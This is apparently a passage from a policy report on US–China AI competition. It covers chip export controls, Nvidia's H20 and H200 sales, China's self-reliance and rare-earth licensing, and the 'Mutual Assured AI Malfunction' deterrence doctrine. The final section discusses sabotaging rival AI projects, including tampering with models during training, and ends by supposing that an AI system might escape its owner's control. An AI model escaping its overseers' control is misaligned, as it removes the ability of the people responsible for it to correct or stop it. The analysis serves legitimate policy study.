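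None of the advocates of selling to China would sell it everything. Sacks opposed selling it the best and latest chips, as Lowe reported in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025). ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* supports a ban on selling advanced AI technology to the Chinese military. It also supports controls on chip-making machines, because it is easier to "control the fishing rod than the fish". The advocates of selling disagree with supporters of denial mostly about finished chips.

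### How sales pay for research

Designing a chip costs about the same whether its maker sells one million or two million of them, so a company that wants to make the best chips needs many customers. ITIF argues that the American market alone is too small to pay for each new generation. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs, and it can spend that money on designing a better chip, which wins more customers. Huawei's sales help it improve its chips and win customers in the same way. When a Chinese company can't buy from Nvidia and turns to Huawei, Nvidia loses money for research and Huawei gains it.

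After the US government restricted the H20 chip in 2025, Nvidia (2025) expected to lose about $8 billion of Chinese sales in one quarter. That was about 15 per cent of the revenue it would otherwise have expected, and twice what it had spent on research and development in the previous quarter.

However, Nvidia spent $7.05 billion on research and development in the quarter that ended in July 2026, up 64 per cent from a year earlier, even though very few licensed chips had reached China (Nvidia, 2026). It also returned $26 billion to shareholders that quarter. Nvidia had that much cash to spare, so a lack of Chinese customers is probably not holding back its research.

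In the following quarter, licensed sales to China brought in $2.4 billion, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion. Nvidia had been spending about 7 per cent of its revenue on research. At that rate, $2.4 billion of sales pays for about two days of research.

The argument works better for a company with thin profits or idle factories. Nvidia's suppliers are short of capacity, so a chip made for a Chinese customer may replace one made for another customer. If American demand for AI fell, Chinese customers would matter much more, and Nvidia might struggle to win them back from Huawei.

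### What dependence is worth

Castro writes in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026) that Chinese AI companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology five years ago. They bought Nvidia's chips and wrote their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt and retest that software, and its engineers have to learn new tools. Each company that stays with CUDA leaves Huawei with one fewer customer to find faults in Huawei's software and write programs for it, which makes Huawei's chips less attractive to the next buyer.

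Lutnick said on television in July 2025 that he wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and their software, Quartz reported. The United States would keep "one step ahead of what they can build". This resembles the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned in 2022, except that how good a chip China could buy would now depend on its own progress.

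Dependence would leave Huawei with less money and fewer users. It would also let the United States threaten to cut off supplies, a serious threat to a country that is adding compute quickly.

Both benefits are hard to have at once, though. A threat works only if the buyer believes it, and a buyer who believes it has good reason to look for another supplier. Castro says companies cannot build billion-dollar businesses on technology that may disappear with the next change of rules or administration. Under the best version of the policy, the seller would therefore promise China a steady supply and give up much of the threat.

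### Building faster at home

Castro wants the United States to strengthen its lead through innovation and investment as well as sales. Most of the money comes from companies. American technology firms will spend $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about thirteen times the $52 billion for chip-making that Sullivan praised. Nvidia is also helping its customers raise money. In August 2026 it announced plans with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to bring more than $500 billion of outside capital into AI infrastructure, subject to final agreements.

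Chinese companies are spending heavily too. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to comply with the export rules. The combined list price is over $35 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

In the United States the main limit is electricity, because developers often wait years for turbines and grid connections. A government can shorten the wait by speeding up permits, building transmission lines or letting data centres run their own generators. Nvidia has secured land, power and building space in Ohio to house its chips, which is unusual for a chip designer and suggests how scarce sites with power have become.

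China has the opposite problem. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States but can't get enough advanced chips. Castro says cheap electricity and fast construction have given it an enormous amount of computing power, much of it unused. This seems to contradict the leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, who complain of a chip shortage. Both could be true if the idle machines are too slow or too scattered to train large models.

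China has tried to overcome its shortage of chips with subsidies. ITIF lists national investment funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. It also cites Chris Miller of Tufts University, who suggests that, with provincial and city money included, China has probably matched America's entire chip subsidy programme almost every year since 2014. Subsidies can fund factories that private investors consider too risky, but they don't give China access to the lithography machines that ASML is not allowed to sell it.

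Public research takes longer to produce benefits. Governments fund work that companies would not, and many of the students who do this work later join companies. But scientists publish much of what they find, so a rival can use it too. The country that funded the research gains an advantage only if its firms apply the results sooner or the researchers stay.

Wide adoption turns compute into economic output, and customers' payments help pay for the data centres. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that if AI matters mainly for the economy, a lead in models has strategic value only once the models spread through the economy, and ideally to allies as well. China may be doing better than the United States at spreading its models abroad. Castro notes that since DeepSeek released R1, new Chinese models have had more downloads than those of any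 other country, although many users may run them on American chips.

Selling American chips to China has a mixed effect because the two countries have different shortages. If American companies can't get electricity for more chips, they lose little by exporting some. But China has the electricity to run nearly any chip it receives, so each sale eases the chip shortage that holds it back most, while the money does little for the American grid.

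### The H20 and H200 sales

On 9 April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China because buyers might use it in a supercomputer, according to a filing by Nvidia. The company had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments.

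The administration reversed the decision in July. Lutnick said China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and linked the renewed sales to a deal over rare-earth magnets, according to Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025). Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and wanted to take market share from Huawei. In August President Trump said Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales.

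The sales did not recover. Some senior Chinese leaders found Lutnick's talk of addiction "insulting", and Beijing told technology companies to halt their H20 orders, according to OODA Loop, which cites the Financial Times. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, called H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025 "insignificant", according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*.

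The United States then offered a much better chip, the H200. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of it and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so its score under the export rules is nearly seven times the H20's, a jump that was hard to describe as staying one step ahead of Huawei.

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials would judge each application individually instead of presuming a refusal. An exporter had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. It also had to certify that its shipments of a chip to China would not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples. TSMC makes the H200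 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China passed through the United States, where the government collected its 25 per cent as an import tariff.

Oddly, under the rule a Chinese company could now hope for a licence to install H200s in Shanghai, but officials would still refuse one by default if it wanted them in Malaysia. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

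China was reluctant to buy. Sacks had already said that it was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). By May Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers, but China's economic planning agency also had to approve each purchase (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). In July Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training models, with total approvals possibly below 200,000 chips. The officials wanted them to favour Chinese chips for running models.

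ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August. Beijing wanted most of the rest kept in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. By early November, about 600,000 were there awaiting shipment to the mainland. Chinese companies still wanted them badly. AsiaOne reports that the price of a server with eight H200s in the unofficial market had roughly tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan.

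Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales came in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt would be permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Commerce Department had filed its rule on foreign data centres the day before her statement. Her statement did not cover the large orders for RTX Pro cards.

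### Compute now, dependence later

Supporters of denial reply that a chip adds to China's compute as soon as a customer switches it on, whereas China may never come to depend on American chips. On Epoch AI's figures, Chinese companies owned about 750,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have raised that total by about 80 per cent, though the increase would have been smaller by November 2026, when the companies owned more. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which Moolenaar chairs, told Lutnick in July 2025 that even the H20 was significantly better than anything Chinese chipmakers could produce.

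Beijing's rationing of the H200 strengthens this reply. Beijing let companies import American chips for training models, where Chinese chips are weak, and tried to reserve the running of models for chips made by Chinese manufacturers. If China can do this, it gets extra compute without becoming much more dependent on American chips, because the imports take few customers from Huawei.

Castro answers that the controls caused the reluctance. Huawei executives have openly acknowledged that American policy contributed to the company's rise. Chinese firms that could not predict the next rule had good reason to invest in suppliers they could control. In 2025 alone, the United States restricted the H20, allowed it again and then approved a chip several times as powerful.

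Castro may be right, but his argument is stronger against having started the controls than for lifting them now. He accepts that Chinese agencies and industry associations often oppose a return to American suppliers even when Washington relaxes its rules. ITIF's own figures also show that China was investing heavily in chips in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls, which supports Feith's view that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway.

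A better answer is that the United States has so much compute that the sales would hardly affect its lead. On the same figures, it has about 10.8 million H100-equivalents. If Chinese companies went from 750,000 to 1.35 million, the gap would shrink by only about 6 per cent, but the United States would go from having about 14 times as much compute as they do to about 8 times as much. Accepting that change is reasonable for somebody who expects the two countries to compete for customers, but probably not for somebody who expects their AI systems to attack each other.

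In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP suggested a compromise to Lutnick. The United States would sell only chips slightly better than the best that China could make in commercial quantities, and it would hold China's total compute to 10 per cent of the American total. Chinese companies would still have a reason to buy American chips, but they would gain much less from them. The cap might leave no room for sales, because China already has about 14 per cent as much compute as the United States, according to Epoch AI's figures for where compute is located.

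### What would show that selling works

If the argument from dependence is right, a long and reliable supply of American chips should slow Huawei's growth and keep Chinese developers writing for CUDA. The H200 sales were only a partial test, because they followed three years of changing restrictions. A fairer test would be whether Beijing relaxed its import limits after several years of stable American policy. If it continued to ration imports, selling chips would do little to make China dependent on the United States.

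Nvidia's halt allows a test in the other direction. Castro would expect Huawei to sell more chips, improve them faster and narrow Nvidia's lead, while in the forecast Feith cites, Nvidia pulls further ahead by 2027. Controls on chip-making machines will also affect the result.

If the argument from revenue is right, American chip companies will spend less on research, or take longer to bring out new generations, when they lose Chinese customers. Nvidia's accounts show no sign of this so far. A fall in demand elsewhere would be a harder test of whether the company can keep up its research and release schedule without Chinese sales.

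Outbuilding China also requires American compute to keep growing faster than Chinese compute, and that growth depends more on power stations and grid connections than on chip sales. If new American data centres remain unfinished for lack of electricity while Huawei's output rises, China could start to catch up even with inferior chips.

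## The case for self-reliance and counter-pressure

Beijing's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 follows from a doctrine that China's leaders state openly. A country that depends on a rival for a vital technology gives that rival a way to coerce it, so it should learn to make the technology itself. Until it can, it should control something the rival needs just as badly.

Xi Jinping (2020), in *国家中长期经济社会发展战略若干重大问题*, a speech on China's medium- and long-term development, set out a strategy for technological self-sufficiency before the chip controls of October 2022. He applied it to AI on 25 April 2025, sixteen days after the United States restricted the H20. He told the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner circle, to "persist in being self-reliant", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). SpaceDaily quotes his call for "building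 an autonomous AI system" and his admission that Chinese industry still had "gaps". That October the Party made technological self-reliance a major goal of its next five-year plan, for the first time in at least a decade, according to South China Morning Post's *China sets technological self-reliance key goal next 5 years*.

In the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated by EUCLERA, the Chinese government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and basic software, and calls for AI hardware and software that are "independent, controllable, and coordinated". *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the research firm Trivium China, notes that the government has not explained what the measures will be. Study Times, the journal of the Central Party School, defended them by arguing that the American and European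 chip acts already use legislation, huge subsidies and local-content requirements for the same purpose.

The H20, an American chip, gives Chinese commentators strong evidence for self-reliance. *Acceleration or Autonomy*, by Wang and Delach, reviews the Chinese debate about whether to buy American chips. Chinese firms had built their systems around the H20, but the US government stopped sales without warning in April 2025. After Washington offered the H200 that December, the state newspaper Economic Daily argued that a temporary loosening could not repair the lost trust.

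### Paying for chips and finding them buyers

China's national chip funds mostly buy shares in companies, so a new factory can raise money without taking on scheduled loan repayments. The three funds that ITIF lists total 687 billion yuan, or about $95 billion. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts all public funding since 2014 at about $150 billion, so provinces, cities and other state programmes presumably supplied much of the rest.

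The new plan will let companies deduct more from their taxable profit for each yuan they spend on research. If the tax rate is 25 per cent and a company can deduct twice what it spends, it saves 50 yuan in tax on every 100 yuan of research instead of 25. The government will also try paying some subsidies only after a team has produced results, so the team bears the risk of failure.

For decades, officials pressed Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips, but the results were disappointing because foreign chips were generally better. The state can at least control its own purchases. In his April 2025 speech, Xi mentioned government procurement as a way to support AI, according to Trivium China (2025), and the plan promises more procurement of products developed in China. Some Chinese AI chips are now on official procurement lists. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators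 to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. In August 2025, regulators steered state-backed buyers away from the H20, and many cancelled contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions, H200 cleared for China under tight controls*.

These orders give Chinese chip makers feedback as well as income. Private firms are harder to direct than state bodies, but CSIS argues that American controls have helped Beijing direct them by making them afraid of losing their foreign suppliers.

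### Rationing Nvidia's chips

Beijing controls purchases of Nvidia's chips mostly through private instructions, which it changes often. In early January 2026 it was planning to let companies buy the H200 for commercial use while barring the military, government agencies, state-owned enterprises and critical infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). A week later, customs officials told their agents to block the chips, and other officials told technology companies to buy them only if absolutely necessary (Dataconomy, *China drafts rules to restrict Nvidia H200 AI chip acquisitions*, 2026). By 28 January, Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy*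 (2026).

The Decoder suspects that the vagueness is deliberate. Officials can let in more chips when Chinese AI models fall behind and fewer when Chinese chips improve. They have also considered requiring each importer of Nvidia chips to buy AI chips from Huawei or a smaller Chinese maker such as Cambricon.

China also cites security as a reason for caution about foreign chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, and state media warned that foreign chips might allow surveillance, tracking or remote shutdown. Nvidia denied wrongdoing. The worry about tracking will be hard to dismiss if the United States requires location checks on exported chips, as Congress was considering in December 2026.

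### Giving models away

A Chinese developer that is short of chips can't easily serve users worldwide from its own data centres. If it publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, foreign users can run the model on their own machines without using the developer's compute. The developer gives up some fees and lets competitors copy its work, but it may gain users it could not have served. The government supports this approach, promising in its five-year plan to promote "globally open-source technology systems" and to build an AI cooperation platform with the countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme.

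Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay*, explains that users might prefer such a model because they can inspect and adapt it, and because its developer can't monitor them or cut them off. Anthropic's foreign customers were cut off in June 2026.

Open-weight releases also weaken any American attempt to withhold models, because withholding delays only people who have no substitute. Commey treats the wait for a substitute as random and assumes that people defending computer systems find one at a rate of 0.7 a year, which gives an average wait of 1/0.7 years, or about 17 months. If a comparable open-weight model is already available, the wait shrinks to the time it takes to get the model running. Commey's model is about release policy in general, but the reasoning fits the Chinese case well.

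Open weights give China much less leverage than minerals do, because it can't take them back. Chinese developers could stop publishing new versions, but their users would keep the old ones. And a foreign company that runs a Chinese model on Nvidia's chips adds nothing to Huawei's sales.

### Licensing minerals

China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Some go into the high-performance magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. Strengthening this position is official policy, and a draft of the five-year plan included it alongside promised breakthroughs in chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China seeks to enhance rare earth advantages, take 'extraordinary measures'*.

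China controls these exports mainly through licences. An exporter of a listed material has to tell the Ministry of Commerce who will use it and for what. Officials can refuse the application, approve it or take their time, and they learn which foreign factories depend on which Chinese materials. For some goods, China has gone further and banned sales to the United States. By early December 2026 it had suspended some of these rules but not others:

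| Rule | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 notice, first clause | Bans exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to US military users or for military purposes | In force |
| 2024 notice, second clause | Generally bans exports to the US of dual-use gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and tightens checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
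| April 2025 | Requires a licence for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025 | Adds five rare earths, processing technology and some battery materials, and covers foreign goods that contain Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The October 2025 rules worked much like the American foreign direct product rule. A foreign manufacturer would have needed a Chinese licence to export a listed product if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value. Officials would have reviewed case by case any request to use the materials to make processors of 14 nanometres or below, which include all the leading AI chips. China couldn't have inspected every foreign factory, but a company that ignored the rules would have risked losing its next shipment of rare earths.

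Beijing suspended the October rules for a year after trade talks with Washington. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, preserving part of a deal between Xi and Trump, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it likewise extended the suspension for the metals in the 2024 notice. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, described that extension as "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The extension is also a threat, because the ban will return at the end of January if Beijing does nothing.

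Zhou said the controls protect China's national security, which is also how Washington justifies its own controls. Chinese officials don't accept that justification from Washington. In November 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to American "overstretching of the concept of national security", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

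### What the strategy costs in compute

Refusing foreign chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers but leaves Chinese laboratories with less compute now. The 400,000 H200s that Beijing approved in January 2026 would have added about half to the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, but only a small fraction had reached the mainland by mid-August. The US State Department caused some of the delay by holding up licences for a security review, according to Wang and Delach. But Beijing was still withholding approval for large-scale imports in November.

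MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* reports that some leaders of Chinese companies complain openly of a chip shortage, but the subject is politically sensitive, so the large technology companies only hint that they need Nvidia's chips in particular. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said more directly that importing advanced chips could relieve the pressure on AI research. His remark deserves some weight because he represents an industry that competes with those imports.

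State media have also admitted the problem. A July 2025 interview in People's Daily acknowledged that the Nvidia chip then available to Chinese buyers could not meet the needs of training trillion-parameter models. Chinese articles in favour of buying warn that a shortage of good chips slows training and limits how many people can use the finished models.

Prices are probably a better guide than public statements to whether Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's. By the end of October 2026, unofficial sellers in mainland China were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, over three times the price of one with H200s, according to AsiaOne. Sellers could hardly ask that much if Chinese chips did the same work.

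Renting machines abroad let Chinese companies avoid part of the cost, until the American rule of November 2026 made this harder. On the day it took effect, Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its global data centre plans, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

### Slow progress and unreliable supply

Critics can point out that China has long spent heavily on chips with disappointing results. The government wanted domestic firms to supply 70 per cent of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but CSIS finds that they reached about 30 per cent. More money may not help much. Trivium China argues that the state can do only so much to shorten chip development, and that officials will have to wait for manufacturers such as SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. Local governments may also be duplicating much of each other's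 work. Zhejiang Province aims to make chips at 7 to 3 nanometres within five years, and Shanghai and Shenzhen have their own programmes.

The target China missed covered every kind of chip, including the simple ones in cars and household appliances, so the miss is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. China could have reached 70 per cent and still lacked AI chips. Counting the AI processors and high-bandwidth memory that its factories make would be a better test.

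Supporters of self-reliance reply that unreliable access to foreign chips is worse than none. Suppose a chip factory needs five years of secure demand to repay its cost, and each year there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington will reopen sales and draw customers back to Nvidia. The chance of five uninterrupted years is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Few investors would accept those odds, but a permanent ban would remove the risk. Beijing can limit imports itself to protect the factory's market whatever Washington decides.

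The reply is convincing about factories and software but not about chips, because the H20s that arrived before April 2025 kept working after the United States stopped the sales. Beijing seems to understand the difference, since it has allowed some chip imports for training. Those imports still leave a weakness, because laboratories that train on Nvidia's chips keep writing their most demanding software for CUDA.

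### What the position predicts

If self-reliance is working, Beijing should need to approve fewer foreign chips as Chinese ones improve, and by 2030 Chinese laboratories should both train and run their best models on Chinese hardware. If Beijing approves large new imports whenever Chinese models fall behind, that would suggest Chinese chipmakers still cannot meet demand.

Counter-pressure should make Washington hesitate before it adds controls. The record so far is mixed. The United States shelved its Affiliates Rule after China threatened to retaliate, but in November 2026 it restricted foreign data centres a week after China extended its rare-earth suspension. The two Chinese suspensions expire in January 2027, and foreign data centres that already serve Chinese companies need American licences by 17 February. If the threat of retaliation works, Washington can be expected to soften or postpone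 that requirement.

The doctrine also applies to China's own customers. If unreliable supply drives buyers to find other sources, foreign manufacturers that must renew their access to Chinese minerals every two months should be funding mines and refineries elsewhere. A rare-earth mine outside China takes around eight years to open, so China probably has until the early 2030s to replace American chips before its leverage from minerals starts to fade.

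## The case for deterrence by threatened attack

China's mineral licences put pressure on the United States without damaging anything it has already built. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) expect states to go much further and threaten one another's most advanced AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out this idea. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a data company, when the paper came out. MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to start a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it in reply.

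The argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state is close to building it and its rivals are not, the rivals are in danger whether or not that state can control the AI. If it keeps control, it could develop weapons that its rivals can't match, and might even be able to disarm their nuclear forces. If it loses control, the AI could threaten everyone. The rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project before it succeeds. The leading state can foresee this, so it holds back.

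If we consider only compute, the weaker state has a stronger motive for sabotage than the leading state. MAIM depends on how the leading state responds to that danger. The threat works best if that state slows its AI development and nobody attacks.

### What the threat depends on

Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. This could turn a small lead into a large one. In 2025, China was only about six months behind the United States, according to Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. If an American laboratory began doing a decade's research in a year, a rival that reached the same point six months later would by then have fallen behind by five years of ordinary research.

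A threatened state could do anything from covertly interfering with a training run to physically attacking data centres, and the milder steps would warn the leader that worse could follow. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, recommend that rivals discuss what would provoke them, allow inspections and avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that a government in favour of MAIM could build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. These proposals are unusual because a government that followed them would be deliberately leaving its most valuable project open to attack.

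The idea appeals to some people who fear superintelligence no matter who builds it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses MAIM as an alternative to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match humans across a broad range of tasks. Mutual deterrence would slow both sides down instead of speeding them up as a race does.

MAIM works only if rivals can see a dangerous project in time and disable it, the leading state believes that they would, and both sides know roughly what would provoke an attack.

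Hendrycks and his co-authors think that states are already in this position and should work to stay in it. If they are right, deterrence has done little to restrain ordinary AI development, since the largest data centres have kept growing quickly. They could reply that MAIM is meant to stop only a bid for dominance, and that no state has made one. That is a fair reply, but it also means that the theory has not yet been tested.

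### Seeing the project and agreeing on a limit

Satellites can find a gigawatt-scale data centre, but it looks much the same from above whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a new model. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably monitoring a rival's progress is harder than the theory assumes. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which has published both sides of the debate. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could hide a project underground or spread it over many sites. Even if the project were visible, foreign analysts might misjudge what the AI could do.

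Hendrycks and Khoja expect spies to learn what satellites can't show. Most AI laboratories have remarkably lax security, they write, so a well-resourced state can get inside information. Delaney also doubts that the United States could stop China from following its technical progress, but points out that China might still misread it. Many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, and even a government that knew exactly what a laboratory had built could fail to predict its effects.

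This makes stability depend on poor security, but governments and companies have other reasons to improve their security. A laboratory that is easy to spy on is also easier to steal models from. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay accepts this and counts model theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. The US government would be unlikely to welcome such theft, since it complains about Chinese laboratories copying American models through distillation.

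A limit is just as hard to define. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a state can approach superintelligence through many small advances, none of which seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as the limit. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could act. They reply that it would take months to years under most projections.

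Another problem with their proposal is that the share of research done by AI can rise gradually. One government might think a laboratory with a few human supervisors was still doing ordinary research, while another might think it had crossed the proposed threshold.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need precise limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threat. But a state loses little by staying well short of that limit, whereas an AI company has commercial reasons to automate more of its research every month, so it would keep moving towards a limit that nobody had defined.

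### Whether an attack would work

Frontier AI projects seem easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that only a few suppliers make the best hardware. Critics at RAND, a research organisation, disagree. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

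The two sides partly have different targets in mind. By Epoch AI's figures, even a site as large as Meta's Prometheus would hold only about 4 per cent of American compute, so an attacker would have to hit many sites to cripple American AI as a whole. Interrupting one laboratory's largest training run would require hitting far fewer.

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the laboratory could then move its work elsewhere or rebuild. Rebuilding a very large data centre would take years, so the attack might cause a useful delay if other companies had no machines to spare. The delay would be very short if the government treated the attack as an emergency and gave the laboratory those companies' chips.

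Sabotaging software might create longer-lasting doubt. Delaney suggests that an attacker could tamper with a model during training, or just claim to have done so. The owner might then refuse to trust the model with military work, even if the claim was false.

Several researchers argue instead that these projects should be better protected because they are vulnerable to attack. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND recommend "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" so that nobody is tempted to attack a few vital ones (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*). Frelinger and Mueller also want a more resilient AI industry, along with defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons (2026, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*).

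Under MAIM, the same precautions could provoke an attack, because a rival would see that it was losing its chance to stop the project. Better protection gives a rival reason to attack sooner if it expects to be conquered, but it can tolerate a well-protected American project if it mainly fears falling behind for a few years.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A state that threatens sabotage has to consider what its victim would do next. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 suggested that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would run that risk to stop an AI project, and think a missile strike would be even worse. Governments also regard training a model as a normal commercial activity and bombing a data centre as an act of war.

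Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once officials understand the danger. They write that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that a bid for total dominance is itself an act of aggression that others may resist. They also think a state could prove it was serious by starting with mild sabotage and gradually escalating.

Even a threat that the leader believes may fail to stop it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state that gives in loses its AI project, which is also what it loses if its rivals attack. It might as well try. Suppose a project costs 100 units and success would be worth 1,000. The leader's expected gain depends on how likely the sabotage is to work and on whether failure costs it anything beyond the project:

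| Chance that sabotage stops the project | Expected gain if failure costs only the project | Expected gain if failure costs another 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 150 |
| 70% | 200 | −150 |
| 90% | 0 | −450 |

If the leader would lose only the project, it should expect to lose by racing only when sabotage is more than 90 per cent likely to work. A further penalty of 500 lowers that threshold to 60 per cent. Adding punishments, such as sanctions or attacks on other infrastructure, could therefore make MAIM a better deterrent. But harsher punishments are more likely to start a war, which makes them harder to threaten convincingly.

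Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might avoid the riskiest methods. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. This is a sensible defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, though Hendrycks and Khoja also believe the stronger claim that the leader would hold back.

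The threat of attack could also speed up AI development. Mazarr warns that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to prevent the attack, so a state that expected sabotage would have a reason to build it quickly.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence works because a country can absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a threshold. Let *p* be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *C* the cost of striking and *D* the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

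*V* = (*C* + (1 − *p*) × *D*) / *p*

If *C* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile for any prize above about 122. If the chance is 10 per cent, the prize must exceed 9,100. Each superpower kept the other's chance of success low by putting missiles where an enemy could not destroy them all at once, such as in submarines.

In the same paper's model of an AI race, however, a larger *D* does not discourage a state from deploying a dangerous AI, because holding back does not protect the state from a disaster that its rival might cause.

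MAIM is meant to discourage the race through the threat of a first strike. Mazarr objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike. MAIM requires both sides to remain able and ready to carry one out. Each would study the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough, and a mistake could start a war. He and his RAND colleagues called this "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in their earlier commentary.

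Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that make nuclear retaliation a good deterrent. They judge that sabotage of AI lacks four of them and may lack the other three. For example, it is often unclear who carried out a cyberattack, and a state may be unable to hit back after an AI-enabled attack. Unlike a missile, an AI system might also escape its owner's control.

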